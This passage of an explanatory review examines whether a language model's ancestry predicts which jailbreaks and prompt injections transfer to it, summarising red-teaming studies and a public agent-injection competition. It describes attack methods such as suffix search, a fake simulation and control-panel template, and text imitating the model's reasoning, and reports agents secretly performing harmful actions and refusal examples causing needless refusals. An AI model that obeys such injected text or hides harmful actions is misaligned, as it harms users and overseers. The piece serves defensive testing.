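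A second test gives better evidence that the models came to share weaknesses. The researchers used a suffix search to build new attacks on each student, before and after distillation, and tried the strong ones on the teacher. In all three pairs, the attacks built after distillation worked better against the teacher. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest student but close to 50% or more for the larger ones. Distilling the student therefore does help the attacker in this case.

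Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's weaknesses. Their results make this plausible and show that two models can become more similar in how they fail without sharing weights or a provider. A more direct test would be to try the distilled student on attacks that worked on the teacher but failed on the student before distillation.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the teacher. Angell's host asked whether any further training might have had the same effect, and Angell said he doubted there was enough evidence to separate the explanations. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the student on its own answers to the same instructions, with the same refusals added. If that copy also began to refuse the role-play prompt, the refusals or the extra training would be a better explanation than the teacher.

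Other traits can also pass through harmless data. In an experiment Angell mentioned, a model prompted to favour owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls. Researchers call this subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that earlier evidence for the effect was qualitative and that nobody had systematically measured its size. They altered the behaviour of two teacher models to varying degrees, trained student models on the teachers' harmless answers, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests.

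The shop's assistant has a similar history, because its vendor trained it partly on a closed model's answers. Experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that, because of this training, a jailbreak a fraudster finds on the assistant is more likely to work on the closed model. The shop would worry more about jailbreaks transferring from the widely attacked closed model to its assistant, but the distillation tests measured transfer only from student to teacher.

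### What shared encodings say about prevention

Angell and colleagues think their results count against the common explanation that jailbreaks work because safety training fails to generalise to unfamiliar prompts. They argue that the encodings contain a flaw that similar models share. The first version of the study recommends safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that check its answers, because an attacker who has distilled a copy can practise against the defences the developer trained into the original.

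The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Two models that encode text alike may also generalise their safety training alike, and would then fail on the same unfamiliar prompts. The advice about external safeguards applies either way, although Nasr and colleagues broke several classifiers by adapting the attack to them.

### Comparing answers

Representation similarity is no use to a customer who can send questions to a model but can't inspect it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare models by their answers instead. They send each model the same m questions and use a separate program to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a model answers a question several times, they average the lists. The behavioural distance between models A and B is

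distance = √[ (1/m) × Σ (difference between A's and B's average answers to question j)² ],

where the sum covers all m questions and each difference is the straight-line distance between the two lists. If two models' answers are 0.6 apart on one question and 0.8 apart on another, their behavioural distance is √[(0.36 + 0.64)/2], or about 0.71. The researchers then place all the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, so that the distances between them stay as close as possible to the measured ones.

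They applied this to 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from a collection of 2,622 prompts in 11 harmful categories and one harmless category. Most were the last messages of longer attacks, sent without the earlier conversation, so the results don't cover gradual pressure over several turns.

A model's position on the map was related to how often attacks succeeded against it. Harmful questions would partly explain this, because models that refuse the same requests give similar answers. But maps built only from harmless questions predicted attack success about as well as maps built from a typical harmful category. A tester might therefore be able to roughly estimate a model's vulnerability without sending it anything harmful.

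### Five questions against the provider's average

Helm and colleagues tested whether behavioural distance could replace a full evaluation. They repeatedly split 79 of the models at random into 50 with known attack success rates and 29 whose rates they had to predict. The provider-family prediction for each of the 29 was the average rate of the known models from the same provider, or of all 50 known models if none came from that provider.

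The researchers' own prediction combined two estimates, one from known models with similar answers and the other from the share of test questions that had succeeded as attacks on the new model. Both depend on how the researchers judged success. One method searched for 30 refusal phrases and counted almost any answer without them as a success. The other used a language model to judge a smaller set of answers.

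The combined prediction was more accurate than the provider average with about five questions, whichever judge was used, and with only one question when the keyword judge was used. A second test was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models. It was scored by precision (the share of flagged models that belonged in that quarter), averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten questions and 0.94 with 50 questions, which is about 2% of the full set.

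Similarity helps most when the tester has very few answers from the new model. With one question, the combined prediction gave the direct result a weight of only 17% and relied mostly on similar models. With 50 questions, the direct result's weight rose to 84%, leaving little need for comparisons with other models.

A standard method from educational testing uses the known models' results to work out how hard each question is, then estimates the new model's resistance from the questions it failed. With ten or more questions, this was more accurate than behavioural distance alone. Adding behavioural distance and the direct result improved it further. With five questions and the keyword judge, the average error fell from 12.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

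The comparison with the provider average favors the new method, which uses five of the new model's answers while the provider average uses none. The provider average is also unreliable because the 50 known models come from up to 24 providers, leaving only about two per provider. A stronger baseline would combine the provider average with the same five answers.

A model's provider is also a poor proxy for its ancestry, so the result shows only that a few answers are more informative than the provider's name, not that they are more informative than an accurate record of which model came from which.

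The prediction also concerns the overall rate at which attacks succeed against a model, whereas a defender may want to know which known attacks will work. Two models could each be vulnerable to 30% of the prompts, with no prompt working on both. Angell and colleagues come closer to identifying which attacks will work, because they track individual prompts from one model to another.

### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

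Helm and colleagues also asked whether defences carry over between similar models. Each defence was a single example of a harmful request followed by a refusal, placed before the prompt. They tested 220 such examples on 99 attacks and chose the best one for each of 23 development models. They then gave the chosen examples to other models and measured how far the attack success rate fell over 550 attacks.

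Thirty of the target models shared a provider with at least one development model, so the researchers could compare three ways of choosing which development model's example to borrow: the nearest on the map, one from the same provider, or one at random. The table shows the results for the first two, and how often the development models answered harmless questions before and after receiving their own best example.

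| Measure | Keyword judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attack success, example from the nearest model | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Fall in attack success, example from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Harmless questions answered, no defence | 73% | 68% |
| Harmless questions answered, with the model's own best example | 41% | 47% |

With the keyword judge, choosing by provider was no better than choosing a development model at random. Choosing the nearest model scored 4.1 points higher than choosing by provider, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. The nearest model's example did better on 14 of the 30 targets, the provider's did better on eight, and they tied on the other eight. The median advantage was 8.7 points on the targets where the nearest model's example did better and 0.8 points where the provider's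 did.

Under the language-model judge, the advantage fell to 0.9 points, a gap that is unlikely to be pure chance but matters little in practice. The keyword judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even an evasive or useless one, so some of the larger advantage it measured may come from examples that made models use refusal phrases more often.

A company defending many models might still save work by choosing a few that represent the rest. On 15 targets that had received every development model's example, the examples from three well-chosen development models gave 93% of the benefit of using all 23 when scored by the keyword judge, and 99% when scored by the language-model judge. The whole transfer experiment took about 1.5 million requests and cost about $1,000.

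The defence also makes models refuse many harmless questions. With their own best examples, the development models answered only 41% of these questions, down from 73%. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by roughly as much, so the examples seem to have made the models refuse more of everything. The experiment may mostly show that similar models respond similarly when pushed to refuse. Choosing the nearest model didn't cause this problem, since borrowed examples produced about as many needless refusals however the researchers chose them.

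Helm and colleagues say their findings may not extend to other kinds of defence. An example placed in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights or the software around it, so the shop can't use the results to decide whether to copy another company's safety training, input filter or refund policy.

### One model, 100 system prompts

In a further experiment, Helm and colleagues changed only a model's system prompt. They chose Gemma-3-4b-it, a small chat model from Google whose attack success rate was closest to the median of the 79 models, and had another model write 100 system prompts for it. Its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, depending on the system prompt.

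All 100 versions had the same weights, tokenizer and ancestors. A prediction based only on ancestry would have given every version the same rate, and would have been wrong by at least 28 points for at least one of them. Knowing which chat model the shop's assistant descends from therefore leaves out the effect of the system prompt, which can be large, and a test of the assistant may be out of date once the shop rewrites that prompt.

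Behavioural distance can reflect these differences because it is measured from the complete system's answers, which the system prompt affects. The combined prediction identified the most vulnerable quarter of the 100 versions with a score of 0.62 from five questions and 0.86 from 50. This was less accurate than for the 79 separate models, but well above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Representation similarity could in principle also reflect a system prompt, but only if the tester included it when recording the hidden states. Angell and colleagues compared models rather than deployed products, and used plain instructions.

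Borrowed defences also helped. A refusal example chosen for one version worked better than random examples on 91% of the versions that received it. But borrowing from the nearest version instead of a random one improved the result by only one percentage point, because 10 of the 21 development versions had the same chosen example. The common ancestor may have been useful here, since one example worked well across versions with very different starting rates.

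The experiment used one small model, and the range comes from the two most extreme of 100 machine-written prompts, so other models and real products may vary less. It also doesn't show whether the system prompt changes which attacks can work or only how many do. The attacks that succeeded on the most resistant version may all have succeeded on the most vulnerable one too. In that case the model's weights would still determine which attacks a defender has to worry about, and the system prompt would determine how many of them succeed.

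## The view that ancestry says little about which attacks will work

A family tree leaves out the system prompt, and some evidence suggests that it is a poor guide even to the model itself. Certain attacks work on models from many companies, so a defender learns little by asking which of those models are related. Others work on one model and fail on another that seems close to it. What ancestry adds to a prediction is the difference between two probabilities:

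gain = P(attack works here | it worked on a relative) − P(attack works here | it worked on an unrelated model).

If an attack that works on one model is equally likely to work on related and unrelated models, ancestry doesn't help a defender predict whether it will work. This holds whether the likelihood is 80% or 5%, and at 80% the defender should run the test regardless of ancestry.

### A public competition

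Most of the evidence that attacks work across model families comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with help from several AI companies and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and let the participant write one piece of the content the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final answer.

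The participants succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, but participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13% of those succeeded. Conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off their filters. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, but the website hid the models' names from participants.

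The results give some support to defenders who judge a model by its provider. Attacks on each of the three Claude models succeeded between 0.5% and 1.3% of the time. General ability explained much less of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Still, a provider's typical rate doesn't tell a defender which attacks will work.

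### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine per model in each scenario, and reran them on the original 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, so at most 2.5% of these attacks worked on every model.

| Where participants found the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
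|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The clearest pattern in how attacks transfer between models depends on the models' resistance, not their ancestry. Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. Gray Swan has published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen and failed on every closed model.

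There is one hint that models from the same provider share more attacks. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only those from Sonnet, also made by Anthropic, succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus. But attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, a third Anthropic model, did not reach that level. Sonnet is more resistant than Haiku, so its attacks would probably transfer better to any target. To tell whether the shared provider or Sonnet's resistance explains the result, researchers would have to compare Sonnet with an equally resistant model from another company. Even that would test the effect of provider rather than ancestry, because the competition did not record whether any of these models was built from another.

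Vulnerability to attacks can change a lot between versions of a model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap is because participants had found 344 of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. Even if all 344 worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 37% of the time on that model, still roughly twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro.

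Each attack ran only once per model, and many failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on. A failure on a different model may therefore be due to chance.

Copying is a more serious problem. Participants could try an attack on Opus after it had worked on several weaker models, and if it succeeded, it would be listed as an Opus attack. The 44 Opus attacks might therefore transfer well because participants had already selected them for working on other models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that copying may have inflated transfer, but suggest that attacks able to overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The results fit both explanations.

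### One template in 21 scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that would work elsewhere with almost no changes. They grouped successful attacks that were nearly alike in meaning and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five groups contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several families. All 63 described the situation as a simulation and added a fake control panel, which led the model to treat the planted text as an instruction from a higher authority.

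Each of the 63 attacks succeeded against one model in one scenario, so they do not show that a single text works on all nine models in all 21 scenarios. Together they cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations. One participant wrote all 63, and the range of models and scenarios they cover partly reflects that person's persistence. Even so, a template that works on several companies' models after a few changes of wording belongs in a defender's tests whatever the model's ancestry.

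The researchers then sorted all the attempts into 27 broader strategies, using language models for most of the work. Text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3%. It was among the three best strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models alike. Emotional appeals had the lowest rate, 1.6%. Success rates therefore varied less between strategies than between models.

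The most effective attack strategies also depended on the agent's work. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of the three types of agent: those that call tools, write code or operate a screen. A defender choosing which strategies to test may learn as much from what the agent does as from its ancestry.

### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has continued the competition. Reflection lists one round in the last quarter of 2025 and five in 2026, the latest in August. Another Gray Swan test suggests that a provider's relative standing may not last. OpenAI's models were close to Anthropic's in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. In that later test, which Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 5, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded ten times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Opus 5. The tests differ, so differences between the models may not fully explain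 the change.

Reflection's tests show large differences among DeepSeek's models. The company sent the same planted instruction to 11 open-weight models, using the same agent software and 949 test cases per model. The attack succeeded in 17.9% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.9% on DeepSeek V4 Pro and none on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A defender who assumed from the name that V4.1 Flash would behave like V4 Flash would have greatly overestimated how often this attack works on it.

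A short policy in the developer's instructions, telling the agent to treat tool results as data, reduced the rate to 0.5% on V4 Flash and from 43.4% to 1.1% on Inkling 1T, another company's model. However, Reflection used AgentDojo's standard attack, which developers could have prepared for, so these low rates are weak evidence of how the models would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Gray Swan also tested Beam, Reflection's model, with an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models. Individual injections rarely worked on Beam, but in most scenarios the attacker found one that worked within 200 attempts. A method of producing attacks can therefore carry over to another model family even when most of the attacks fail there.

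### Machine-made strings that fail to transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones, and many researchers concluded that such strings transfer easily. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran the same kind of search on 25 harmful requests for up to 24 hours, then measured how much adding the string raised the success rate over the plain request. If a model answers 10% of plain requests and 30% with the string added, the effect is 20 percentage points.

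Attack strings built on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and also worked on MPT-7B-Chat, which comes from a different company. They had almost no effect on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other automated attacks gave similarly uneven results. One of them produces fluent sentences, so the failures are not limited to strings that look like nonsense.

This does not contradict the 2023 measurements. When Meade and colleagues used the original settings, they got similar results for the open models that both studies tested. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models.

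Attack strings built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. This is weak evidence against ancestry as a predictor, because the two models share a name but are not related by descent. The strings built on the larger model also raised the attack success rate on that model by only four points on average, so there was very little effect to transfer. The result therefore does not conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that many suffixes still work after a model is fine-tuned.

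### How a model learned to refuse

The developers of the six resistant models had also trained them on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation), while the developers of the other seven had relied on supervised fine-tuning. This difference mattered even when the attacker ran the search directly on the target model. After 100 steps, the strings had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat or on the Starling model that Meade and colleagues used for comparison, but they had already raised the success rate by 40 points or more on models aligned by fine-tuning.

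One of the team's experiments shows why alignment method rivals ancestry as a predictor. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the new model shared a base with the chat model and had learned to imitate it. It refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as some of the preference-optimised models, but the search broke it within a few steps. The imitation was easier to break than the chat model, which a defender could have predicted from the difference in training methods but not from the models' shared ancestry.

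Another experiment in the same study weakens this argument. Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by fine-tuning and the other by preference optimisation, and found both about equally easy to break. This was the most controlled comparison of the two methods. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference optimisation to show an advantage. The method itself may also matter less than the effort that usually accompanies it, since human testers had attacked several of the resistant models extensively before release.

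The label is less useful for newer models, because many developers now use preference optimisation or other reinforcement learning. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attack methods on ten models. Six of the ten had training of this kind, according to the review, yet the attacks' average success rate against those six ranged from 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 62% for DeepSeek-v3. One search-based attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although Meta had used preference optimisation on it. To predict how such a model will respond to attacks, a defender would need to know much more about its training than the name of the method.

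### From one Qwen model to its relatives and rivals

If ancestry mattered greatly, attacks built on one Qwen model should work especially well on other Qwen models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide figures for a rough check in *JailBound*. They improved a set of jailbreak prompts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by changing the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model, then used software to convert the results back into text. They sent this text to other models without adapting it further.

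The table compares success rates for the starting prompts and the improved ones. The rate for the improved prompts is an average for two versions of the search.

| Target | Starting prompts | Improved on Qwen2.5-14B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 25.2 points |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 28.2 points |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 points |
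| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% | 20.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 19.8 points |

Success rates rose by an average of about 24 points on the two Qwen models and 23 points on the other four, and the largest rise was on Google's Gemma. On this evidence, belonging to the same family added almost nothing. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest success rate, but it was also the most vulnerable to the starting prompts, so its high rate does not by itself show a family effect.

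The check tests the family name more than actual descent, and Wu and colleagues did not separate the effect of family from that of size or safety training. The improved prompts succeeded less often on closed models, at 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but filters around those services may account for some of the difference.

One version of the search looked for prompts that worked strongly and steadily on the source model, and the other looked for prompts near the point where a small change could switch the model between refusing and answering. The steady prompts succeeded more often on the source, at 64.5% against 58.0%, but the sensitive prompts unexpectedly did better on every other target, for example at 25.5% against 16.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Angell and colleagues found that a prompt's strength on one model helps predict its success on another. They compared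 individual prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues compared two collections, so both results can be true. Even so, the attack with the highest success rate on a related model may not be the most dangerous one to a defender's own model.

### Attacks that do better on the target

Some attacks even work better on the target than on the model they were built for. Xu and colleagues built prompts on four source models and tried them on three others. For each attack method they calculated

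transfer ratio = success rate on the target / success rate on the source.

Three of the 13 methods had an average ratio above 1: PAIR (1.34), Flip (1.32) and DrAttack (2.62). The researchers attribute this to some sources having stronger safety training than the targets. A prompt written for a well-defended model may fail on that model but still work on a weaker one.

DrAttack's ratio overstates its danger, since its average success rate on the targets was only 11%. The ratio is high because the method barely worked on some of the sources. It succeeded on 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, and an 11% success rate on a target would be more than four times that. The ratio also counts prompts that failed on the source but worked on the target, which Tan and colleagues' transfer success rate excludes.

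Models from one provider can also respond very differently to the same method, even when the attacker applies it to each model directly. Xu and colleagues found this with three Qwen models:

| Attack method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive: searches for effective tokens and wording | 96% | 0% | 95% |
| ReNeLLM: hides the request in another task | 82% | 0% | 81% |
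| GPTFuzzer: varies existing jailbreak templates | 87.5% | 15.5% | 56% |
| ActorBreaker: builds up over several turns | 79.5% | 73% | 64.5% |

Qwen2.5-Max resisted the first two methods completely, but they usually worked on an older and a newer Qwen model. All three were vulnerable to the gradual attack, as were many models from other companies. The gradual attack's success rate averaged 61% across all ten models.

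### Whether human-written and machine-made attacks transfer differently

Those who think ancestry matters can reply that this evidence mixes two kinds of attack. A person who writes a false simulation or a persuasive story relies on behaviors that most chat models share, such as following instructions and staying in character. A search program adjusts tokens to suit one model's weights, which pass from parent to child. Ancestry could therefore matter a great deal for attacks found by search but hardly at all for those written by people.

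Several of the results fit the reply. People wrote the competition template that worked on nine models. As the reply predicts, Meade and colleagues found that machine-made strings often failed on separately trained models, and Tan and colleagues found that suffixes built on a model's own parent worked better than suffixes built on unrelated parents.

Other results don't fit the division between attacks that use search and attacks that don't. Wu and colleagues used a search program, but the improvement carried over to other families just as well as it did to Qwen models. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, prompts from LLM-Adaptive, which also searches for effective tokens, transferred best, at 43%. CipherChat, which encodes requests and needs no search, reached only 4%. People in the competition wrote the 95 attacks on Qwen that failed on every closed model.

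The weakness an attack exploits seems to matter more than whether a person or a program wrote the attack. LLM-Adaptive relies on a model's tendency to keep complying once its reply opens with agreement, which almost every language model has to some degree, whereas a cipher attack needs a model that can read the cipher. Many attacks also have mixed origins. GPTFuzzer, for example, is a program that starts from templates written by people.

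Xu and colleagues' results also show that a method can be general when its individual prompts are not. To measure how widely each method worked, they calculated

concentration = Σ (success rate on model i / sum of the success rates on all models)².

With ten models, the score is 0.10 if a method works equally well on all ten and 1 if it works on only one. All 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so each worked on a broad range of models when aimed at them directly. GPTFuzzer, for example, succeeded on 52% of requests on average. When the researchers moved finished GPTFuzzer prompts to other models, the success rate was 8%. The two figures come from different targets, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the prompts had become fitted to the models they were developed on.

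Copying makes the competition a weak test of the reply. Participants could adjust a template by hand until it worked on the next model, as a search program would, and each adjusted version counted as another success for the same group. The template's spread therefore shows that a method was general, but is weaker evidence about any single text. Organisers could remove most of the copying by assigning each participant to one model. If two of those models were a parent and its fine-tune, the organisers could also see whether people working separately found more of the same attacks on related models than on unrelated ones.

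## Using ancestry to choose tests and defences

Few teams defending a single product have time to run every published attack against it, so the order of the tests matters. A model's ancestry can help them choose that order even if it is a poor predictor of which attacks will work, as long as they keep testing after the first attacks fail.

### Starting with the attacks that worked on the parent

Suppose the shop's vendor has a library of 1,000 attacks, and 100 of them work on the assistant's parent, a chat model. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, between about a third and nine-tenths of the attacks that worked on a parent still worked after fine-tuning, depending on the parent and the method. If half of the 100 work on the assistant, along with 2% of the other 900, the assistant is vulnerable to 50 + 18 = 68 attacks in the library. The vendor would find 50 of these by running only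 the 100 attacks that worked on the parent, a tenth of the library, whereas 100 attacks picked at random would find about seven.

If the vendor stopped there, it would miss the other 18. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's refusals, so plain harmful requests should come early in the list, along with templates that have worked on many companies' models. The vendor should run these tests on the finished product, because a limit in the refund tool can make a successful injection harmless.

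### The parent's record as a starting estimate

The parent's record can also provide a first guess at how often attacks will succeed on the child. Suppose that attacks on another parent succeeded 400 times in 1,000. The team doesn't know how closely the child resembles this parent, so it gives the record the weight of only ten tests, four of them successful. After n direct tests of the child with s successes, the estimate is

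estimate = (4 + s) / (10 + n).

The direct tests have a weight of n / (10 + n), and the parent's record has the rest. If one direct test in ten succeeds, the estimate changes like this:

| Direct tests | Successes | Weight of the direct tests | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 13% |

The direct tests and the family record count equally after ten tests, and beyond that the direct tests count for more. After a hundred, the record raises the estimate by less than three percentage points. The estimate also becomes more certain, as its standard deviation falls from about nine points after ten tests to about three after a hundred.

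The weight of ten reflects how relevant the parent seems, however many tests it has had. If the team had counted all 1,000 of the parent's tests in full, 100 direct tests with ten successes would have lowered the estimate only to 37%. A weight of ten is at least plausible, since direct tests then make up 9% of the estimate after one question and 83% after 50, compared with the 17% and 84% that Helm and colleagues found. But their first guess came from models with similar answers, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for a recorded parent.

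Half of the vendor's first 100 attacks succeed because the vendor chose ones that had worked on the parent, but the success rate over the whole library is 6.8%. The vendor should therefore use the ordered list to find weaknesses and directly test a separate random sample of the library to estimate the success rate.

If the vendor replaces the parent with another model, the old direct test results no longer apply. The team has to start again from the new parent's record and rerun the attacks that worked before. It should also retest after the system prompt changes.

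### Where developers record ancestry

Developers record a model's parent in three main places. The first is the model card, a mostly free-text description that comes with the model. The second is base_model, a metadata field on Hugging Face. The third is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets and other models. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to check which of their programs contain a faulty component. CycloneDX, a common format for both, has a field for a component's ancestors.

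All of these depend on what developers choose to write. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking lineage, says Hugging Face's record of which models were fine-tuned from which is "almost entirely on the honor system", because the base_model field is optional and nobody verifies it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 29.6% of about 1.9 million models had this field in August 2025. Some of the remaining models have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch.

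Estimates of how many models have a model card conflict. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models, with a median length of about 240 words, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that over 60% of models have none. Both studies date from 2025, so the site's growth is unlikely to explain the gap. They may have counted different things as a card. Popular models are better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, although their quality was very uneven.

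A tester can fill some gaps in a model's metadata by reading its card, but often won't find the parent named there. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 cases in which the parent was known and searched the text of the child's card, excluding its metadata, for model names. The correct parent was among the names found in 54.3% of cases.

Bills of materials have the same gaps when software compiles them from public pages. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every document had the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number, but the fields for model-card information were 19.5% complete on average. About 39% of the documents listed datasets. The score has no separate category for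 ancestry, so a high score wouldn't guarantee that a document names the model's parent.

Some entries in the parent field are useless or incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) excluded generic names, local file paths and models listed as their own parent. For merged models, it kept only the parent with the most downloads. This avoids counting a merge several times, but a tester who did the same with the hobbyist's merge would miss attacks that work on the other parent.

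### Working out an undisclosed parent

A tester who has the weights can compare them with those of possible parents. *modelDNA* does this with samples of the weights, and can also estimate the recipe of a merge. It looks for the proportions α₁, α₂ and so on that make

α₁ × (first parent's weights) + α₂ × (second parent's weights) + …

as close as possible to the merged weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover whole family trees so that users can check the ancestry a provider reports, but its method needs partial access to the inside of the models.

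The shop can only ask its assistant questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same varied prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a group of unrelated models. Unrelated models sometimes agree by coincidence, so the tester checks whether the child agrees with the parent significantly more often than that.

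Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for shared mistakes instead, much as a teacher might suspect copying when two pupils give the same odd wrong answer. Their test, Stemma, works in three steps:

1. It gives the parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps those that the parent answers wrongly, with confidence, in whatever order the options appear.
2. It favours questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake, and chooses 40.
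3. It asks the suspected child each question with the options in four different orders, and measures how often the child gives the parent's answer.

In one example, a chat model made from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of the 40 chosen questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which is from the same company but has a separate ancestry, did so for 10. With 40 random questions, the chat model matched the parent on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21. The test can therefore distinguish shared ancestry from a shared provider, which many of the transfer studies could not do.

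Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. The related models included fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies and distilled models. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones, compared with 19.4% for the best of four earlier methods. Much of that advantage came from prompt format, because the earlier methods did little better than chance when the tester prompted the parent with plain text and the child through a chat template. When both received plain text, the best earlier method detected 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma 89.8%.

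A 1% error rate can still produce many false matches. Suppose a tester compares the shop's assistant with 100 possible parents, only one of which is the real parent. On average, the tester will find 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so slightly less than half of the matches will be correct. The 1% is also a rough figure, because it is based on about seven false matches among 672 unrelated pairs.

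*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst failure of a lineage tool, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's score as the only basis for a claim that somebody copied a model. But a tester choosing which attacks to run first can accept a looser threshold for a match than a court should, because a false match wastes some tests, while a missed match can leave the most useful attacks until last.

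Stemma still recognised 93.5% of related pairs in a separate test that changed the system prompt, added retrieved documents or altered the sampling settings. But that test used only released chat models, without further fine-tuning. The shop's assistant combines a merge, fine-tuning, compression and a new system prompt. It may also refuse to answer quiz questions unrelated to kettles, and Stemma counts an unusable answer as a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues did not test cases where a provider tries to hide a model's origin.

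The shop could use the same kind of test to notice if the vendor changes the model without telling it. Zhou and colleagues found that the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider all require the provider's help. But the shop can save its assistant's answers to a fixed set of questions, then repeat the questions every month and compare the answers. A sharp drop in agreement wouldn't prove that the vendor had replaced the model, but it would be a good reason to ask the vendor and repeat the security tests.

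### Warning the makers of descendants

With ordinary software, the maker of a faulty component can publish a warning, and companies can check their bills of materials for that component. There appears to be no comparable public scheme for attacks on language models. The company that published the assistant's ancestor could search Hugging Face for models that name it as their parent, but the search would miss private products like the shop's and models whose parent field is empty.

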